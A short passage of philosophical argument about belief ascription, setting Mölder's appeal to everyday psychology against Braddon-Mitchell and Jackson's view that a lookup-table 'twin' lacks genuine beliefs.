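Mölder himself relies on everyday psychology to determine what kinds of thing can have beliefs. He cites experiments in which people readily ascribed beliefs and intentions to groups and robots but were less willing to ascribe pain to them. He infers that not every kind of mental state requires a brain. By the same method, whether the twin believes that it will rain would depend on whether people would still say so, without needing to correct themselves, once they knew about the table. Mölder holds that a hidden fact cannot overrule the ordinary criteria for belief if it plays no part in ordinary practice, which supports counting the twin as a believer. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson can reply that people do care where apparent thinking comes from, and that they stop admiring the man with two chessboards as soon as they learn how he chooses his moves.
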